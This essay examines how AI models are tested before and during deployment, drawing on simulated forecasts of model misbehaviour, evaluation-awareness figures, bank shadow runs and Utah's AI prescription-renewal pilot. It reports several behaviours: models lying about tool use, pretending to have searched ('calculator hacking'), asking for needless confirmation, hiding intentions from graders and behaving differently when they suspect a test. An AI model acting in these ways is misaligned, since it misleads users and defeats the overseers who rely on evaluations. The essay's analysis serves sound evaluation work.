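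This advantage is harder to keep when an agent uses tools. Running its commands on live systems could cause the very harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model invent the results. When that simulator had little information, GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated records side by side and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

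#### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while tests built from difficult prompts correctly predicted 7. Across all the kinds of behaviour the researchers tracked, including misaligned actions such as lying about tools, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

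Forecasting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour with a very simple alternative, which was to assume that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The simulations did better on 11 of the 20 but had no lower error on average. Some of the forecasts were excellent and others were badly wrong, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
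|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is plausible, but a bank with a similar fault in its shadow system would not discover the fault until the model was live.

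The average was weak partly because many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was hard to beat. The simulations did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before they had looked at the results.

#### What the simulations can and cannot answer

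The method doesn't compare the model with a human decision-maker, so it can't show whether a person would have answered better, but it also doesn't treat human decisions as correct. A search for invented facts can therefore find them even where a human expert would have made the same claim. The result depends instead on the list of behaviours and on the models that grade them. To detect deception, the graders rely heavily on the new model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave important steps out of it or learn to disguise their intentions.

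The researchers also searched for kinds of misalignment that were not on their list. They found that this search would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. Calculator hacking was the only new kind they knew of in the period, so this result is limited evidence that the search would catch others.

Replaying old cases makes it much easier to look for rare failures, because researchers do not have to wait for new cases. But finding an unfamiliar behaviour takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed they would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new behaviours and a 5% chance of missing any of them, they could rule out only new behaviours that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. Even for familiar behaviours, OpenAI does not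 expect the method to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

The simulated replies also have no effects. The new model writes one reply to a conversation that an older model helped create, and the user never responds to it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they caution that their results may not hold if a new model gains very different powers. An agent that has only drafted payments might behave differently when it can send them, even if it never suspects a test.

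### Evaluation awareness in recent safety assessments

AI companies have not solved these problems for their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. It is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also says evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

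The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not an independent test of the models. But if the risk is low because capabilities are limited, a good safety record with today's models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

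Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published safety assessment of the model, gives results from artificial scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity to look for cases in which it treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. The post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports these shares:

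| Model | Scenarios in which test awareness seemed to affect a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know whether the tests make the model look too safe or too dangerous. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of scenarios when it suspects a test and 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, the tests would give a misbehaviour rate of 3.3%, but the rate in real use, where it rarely suspects a test, would be close to 5%. If the two rates were reversed, because the model was more reckless when it thought nothing was real, the tests would give 2.7% and the rate in real use would be close to 1%.

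Comparing the scenarios in which the model suspected a test with the others would not be enough to show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. A scenario with an unusually strong temptation may both look more artificial and provoke more bad behaviour. Researchers would need to change the model's suspicion within the same scenario and measure whether its actions change, as Anthropic did when it added evidence that Mythos 5's surroundings were real.

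## Deciding whether to let the model act

At the end of a shadow run, the bank has to decide what the model may do next. It could reject the model, fix a fault and repeat the comparison, show the model's output to officers, or let the model decide some loans alone. Each finding supports a fairly narrow claim and usually suggests the next test:

| Finding | Claim it supports | Next test |
|---|---|---|
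| The model and an officer disagree about as often as two officers do | The model's decisions are not unusual overall | Check the direction of the divergences for each kind of applicant |
| Blinded reviewers rate the model's decisions at least as highly as the officers', including in a sample of agreements | The model decides well, given what is in the files | Lend to a random sample of the applicants whom only the model approved |
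| At the same approval rate, the model's borrowers default less often | The model chooses better borrowers among applicants like these | Show its output to some officers, chosen at random |
| The two sides' estimates agree but their thresholds differ | Either the model or the officers may have the wrong aims | Ask the managers which trade-off they want, correct the threshold and run the comparison again |
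| The model resists hidden instructions in test files | It can resist the tricks the bank tried | Try new tricks, and limit what the model can do without approval |
| Officers who see the output decide better than officers who don't | The officers and the model work well together | Let the model decide small, low-risk loans alone |
| The model stays within its limits on those loans | It works on loans of that kind | Add another kind of loan |

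The bank does not have to reach the last row. If officers do best with the model as an adviser, the bank can leave the decisions with them.

### Setting limits before the run

An overall agreement rate is a poor criterion because it gives every divergence the same weight. Suppose two models each produce the loan table, with 86% agreement and 600 approvals of applicants whom the officers declined. The bank gains $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default. If all 600 of the first model's applicants have a 12% risk of default, approving them costs the bank an average of $200 each, or $120,000 in total. If 550 of the second model's applicants have a 12% risk and the other 50 are probable frauds with a 90% risk, the expected loss is $510,000, of which the 50 probable frauds account for $400,000.

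The bank should therefore set at least three separate limits. One is for severe errors, such as lending to someone using a stolen identity. The bank should define severe errors by their consequences and decide how many test cases it needs, since the error rate could still be 1.2% even if 250 cases show no errors.

Another limit applies to each important group of applicants. In the earlier example, the model approved 80 of 400 seasonal workers and the officers approved 240. A manager who first sees this after the run could dismiss it because it affects only 4% of applications. That is harder to do if the bank has already agreed not to let the model decide applications from any named group where its approval rate differs from the officers' by more than, say, 10 percentage points.

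The last limit is for divergences that reviewers can't resolve. Reviewers read 150 of the files that only the model approved and considered 30 of the approvals poor. If they answered "cannot tell" on another 30, the true share of poor approvals could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. A bank that drops the unresolved files will report 25%. It should count all the unresolved files as poor approvals and check whether the model still passes.

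Setting the limits early matters because the people who judge the results often want the model to succeed. By the end of the run they may have spent months on it and promised savings to their managers. They may have good reasons to change a limit, but they should have to record the change and explain it.

### Releasing the model in stages

In a staged release, the model gets more authority in steps and loses it if it exceeds a limit. The bank might first show the output to half of its officers. It could then let the model decide loans under $5,000 to applicants with an estimated risk below 3%, with an officer checking each decision before it takes effect, and later remove that check. California similarly requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them.

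At every stage, the bank should send a random 5% of applications to officers who can't see the model's output. Without this group, the comparison ends when the model goes live, and the bank can't tell whether a rise in defaults comes from the model or from a weaker economy. If the supplier changes the model, the new version should run in shadow mode first, because the earlier results came from the old one.

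### When people can see the output

A shadow run measures the model and the officers separately, so it can't predict how well they will work together. In an earlier example, the officers made 1,000 errors on the 10,000 applications and the model made 800, with 200 in common. The same shadow log is compatible with very different results once officers see the model's decisions. They would make only the 200 shared errors if they always knew which side was right, 800 if they always followed the model, and 1,600 if they rejected its decisions when it was right and accepted them when it was wrong.

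The total could exceed 1,600 if officers change how they work. An officer who used to phone an applicant's employer may stop when the screen already shows "approve, 6%". The officer then makes mistakes that neither the officers nor the model made in the shadow run.

A model's score can be a poor guide to how well people score when using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

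Deferring to the model can be just as harmful. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly gave 44 physicians in Pakistan either sound AI advice on six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice, even though all the physicians had been trained to use AI. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, because deferring on a written case puts no patient at risk.

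The law can also push people towards the machine's answer. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient who sued, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. The share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A radiologist who expects such reactions has a reason to follow a flag even when the scan looks normal.

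In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading first seems to offer some legal protection. It also preserves an independent human judgement, so a hospital can continue the comparison after the model goes live.

### Two studies of models that became visible

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) examines the move from running a tool in the background to showing clinicians its output at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and gives a green, yellow or red signal. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians could see the signals, while for the others the tool ran in the background, so the researchers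 knew which warnings it would have given.

Independent physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians who could see the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who could not. A shadow run alone could not have produced these figures, because they depend on how clinicians responded to the warnings.

Early in the study, clinicians in both groups ended more than a third of visits with an unresolved red warning. After Penda began coaching clinicians and tracking their use of the tool, the share fell to about 20% in the group that could see the warnings and stayed near 40% in the other. A hospital that installs the same software without the coaching could get a much weaker result.

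The reviewers judged written records, so part of the improvement may be better note-taking, which the tool encourages. Among patients who answered a follow-up survey, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI helped run the study. Still, the study is much better evidence for using the tool than a high agreement rate would have been.

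A simple before-and-after comparison is harder to trust. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares 86,884 hospital encounters before clinicians could see Epic's sepsis score with 14,254 afterwards. In the later period, 1.21% of patients died, but a model trained on the earlier period predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, at 43.5% rather than 47.0%.

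The score may not explain the whole one-third reduction in deaths. The study had no randomised control group, and the later period covered only four months, from late August to late December. The share of patients with sepsis also fell. An alert can help clinicians treat sepsis earlier, but how it would make sepsis rarer is less obvious, so the two periods may have differed in their patients or in how sepsis was recorded.

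### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs through an AI system from Doctronic. The system checks the patient's identity and the existing prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The state has temporarily waived the rules that prevent software from authorising renewals.

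The plan is a staged release that does not begin with a shadow run. Doctronic's application cites the company's own 2025 comparison with urgent care clinicians, which tested diagnoses and treatment plans for new complaints, not renewals.

#### Results from the first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the figures from the state's data sheet. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and too cautious in 31%. As shares of all cases, the results are:

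| AI's choice | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 65.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Refer to a physician | 19.3% | 8.7% | 28% |
| Total | 84.8% | 15.2% | 100% |

The physicians therefore agreed with about 85% of the AI's choices overall. The two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences, since an unnecessary referral wastes time and an unsafe renewal can injure someone.

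Doctronic has described its results as 97% agreement with human doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, this is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first did not approve. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and the second approved about 6 of the other 9.

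Under this procedure, a second opinion can only raise the figure. Suppose the second physicians had read all 100 files and had also asked for more information on 9, including the 3 on which both physicians hesitated. They would then have questioned 6 renewals that the first physicians approved. At least one physician would still have approved 97 of the 100, but both would have approved only 85. So 97% is the correct share of renewals that at least one physician approved, but it is misleading as a measure of agreement.

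These percentages probably leave out many requests that ended earlier in the process. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarises later data published by the radio station KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter, far below 72%.

Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If those were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, they made up more than 2%. That rate is a better starting point for estimating what might happen without physicians than the absence of reported injuries. It does not mean that 2% of patients were harmed, because physicians were there to stop the renewals.

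#### Why this is not a shadow comparison

Physicians in Utah see the AI's finished recommendation before they approve it or ask for more information. The 9% is therefore an override rate, and automation bias could make the AI look better than it is.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician might never learn of it, and the case would count as an agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that can be missing from the system's pharmacy records, including blood test results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses, and notes from a specialist who has told the patient to stop the drug. The office argues that many ordinary renewals rely on equally incomplete records. That is a fair point about the standard of care, but it doesn't make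 the agreement rate more informative.

The reviewers in the published results were Doctronic's own physicians. Their employer needs good results to move to the next phase, and some of them may have helped design the system, though they may still have been conscientious. The company also provided the risk ratings for cases of disagreement. After about three months, the state's AI office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that these ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

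In March, a commentary summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures. Their results will deserve more weight than the company's, especially if the clinicians read a random sample that includes renewals the first physician approved.

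*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. The agreement between reviewers would be a useful baseline if two physicians had independently read the same randomly chosen files. But the second readings that Fierce Healthcare describes covered only renewals that the first physician had declined to approve, which are the cases physicians are most likely to disagree on.

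Utah could still run a proper comparison at modest cost. For a few hundred random requests, a physician from outside the company could open the patient's full record, speak to the patient and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

#### The medical board's objections

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the drug's dose, side effects, interactions and effectiveness, and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

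The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It adds that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

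This is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension. But if patients are safe because physicians check every renewal, months without a serious incident are evidence about the AI and the physicians together. The next phases remove the physicians' advance check, so the pilot's safety record isn't strong evidence that those phases will be safe.

The objection about reassessment applies directly to the agreement rate. If a proper renewal includes looking for problems the patient hasn't mentioned, a physician who approves the AI's summary may be repeating the AI's failure to look for them. The American College of Physicians has raised a similar concern about approvals without a physician's review at the time.

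Later events partly supported the critics. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards questioned some drugs on the list, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. According to the office's memo, the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the office proposed blood tests for some that remained. People with relevant expertise found these problems by reading the list, after a high agreement rate had failed to settle whether those drugs belonged on it.

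#### The phases and their quotas

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

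Other accounts differ. Nonalgorithmic gives the first quota as 250 requests in each class of medicines. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a quota for each would require more than 2,000 advance reviews instead of 250. It would also prevent hundreds of allergy and cholesterol renewals from counting as evidence about blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase.

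The agreement names benchmarks for each phase but sets no pass marks. For example, the company must measure how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement doesn't specify whether 91% is good enough or how many unsafe renewals would stop the pilot. One benchmark, the share of requests the AI approves, could reward leniency. The state says the system must show consistent safety before it advances, but without pass marks, the state and the company can decide what that means after seeing the results.

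The final quota is also small. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is at most about 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample is three to seven renewals a month. Even if the service grew to 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would be 50, and reviewers would see an error that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals about once every 20 months.

The company may also change the system between phases. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more drugs where physicians found it too cautious. The state's office has said it is in no hurry to see this change. A less cautious version would need its own advance reviews, because the 91% figure applies to the cautious one.

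In November, Utah published a draft law that would define meaningful review of clinical AI. According to Nonalgorithmic, a clinician would have to evaluate each output for the specific patient before the patient received it, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking only a sample of outputs or checking them afterwards would not count. By that definition, the pilot's second and third phases have no meaningful review, although the draft would still allow them under a special agreement with the state.

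The evidence so far supports keeping physicians' advance review and running a blinded comparison, but not letting the AI renew all the listed drugs alone. A trial of unsupervised renewals for a few low-risk drugs might be reasonable later, if the state sets pass marks first and the independent reviewers find few serious errors.

### What US rules ask for

In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the new guidance, a bank that plans to rely on a model should first check that the design and data suit the purpose, test the model, and have people sufficiently independent of its developers challenge it. Once the model is in use, the bank should monitor it, compare its predictions with outcomes, and reassess it when the model or the market changes. The guidance is not binding and does not prescribe a shadow run, but a shadow run can provide much of the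 evidence needed for these checks. The guidance also does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank has less official direction for a language model agent that handles loans than for an ordinary scoring model.

Medical software must meet a stricter standard if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a device. Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The riskiest devices generally need clinical evidence of their own. After sale, the maker must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, which lets the maker update a model within agreed limits without a new application. These rules don't guarantee that a particular hospital has tested the device on its own patients.

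Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption relies on clinicians doing this review, but the evidence on deference suggests that they often won't.

Doctronic's position is less clear. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the company's executives regard the system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Some experts believe the system has moved into areas the FDA regulates. The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine* acknowledges that there is no standard way to report near misses and no clear boundary between a pilot, an experiment and deployment.

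Hospitals may soon have to ask for themselves how a predictive tool was built and how it performs. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to provide this information. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to obtain it before using a tool. They would also have to record which version is running, which patients the tool is for, who may act on its output and whom to tell when it fails.
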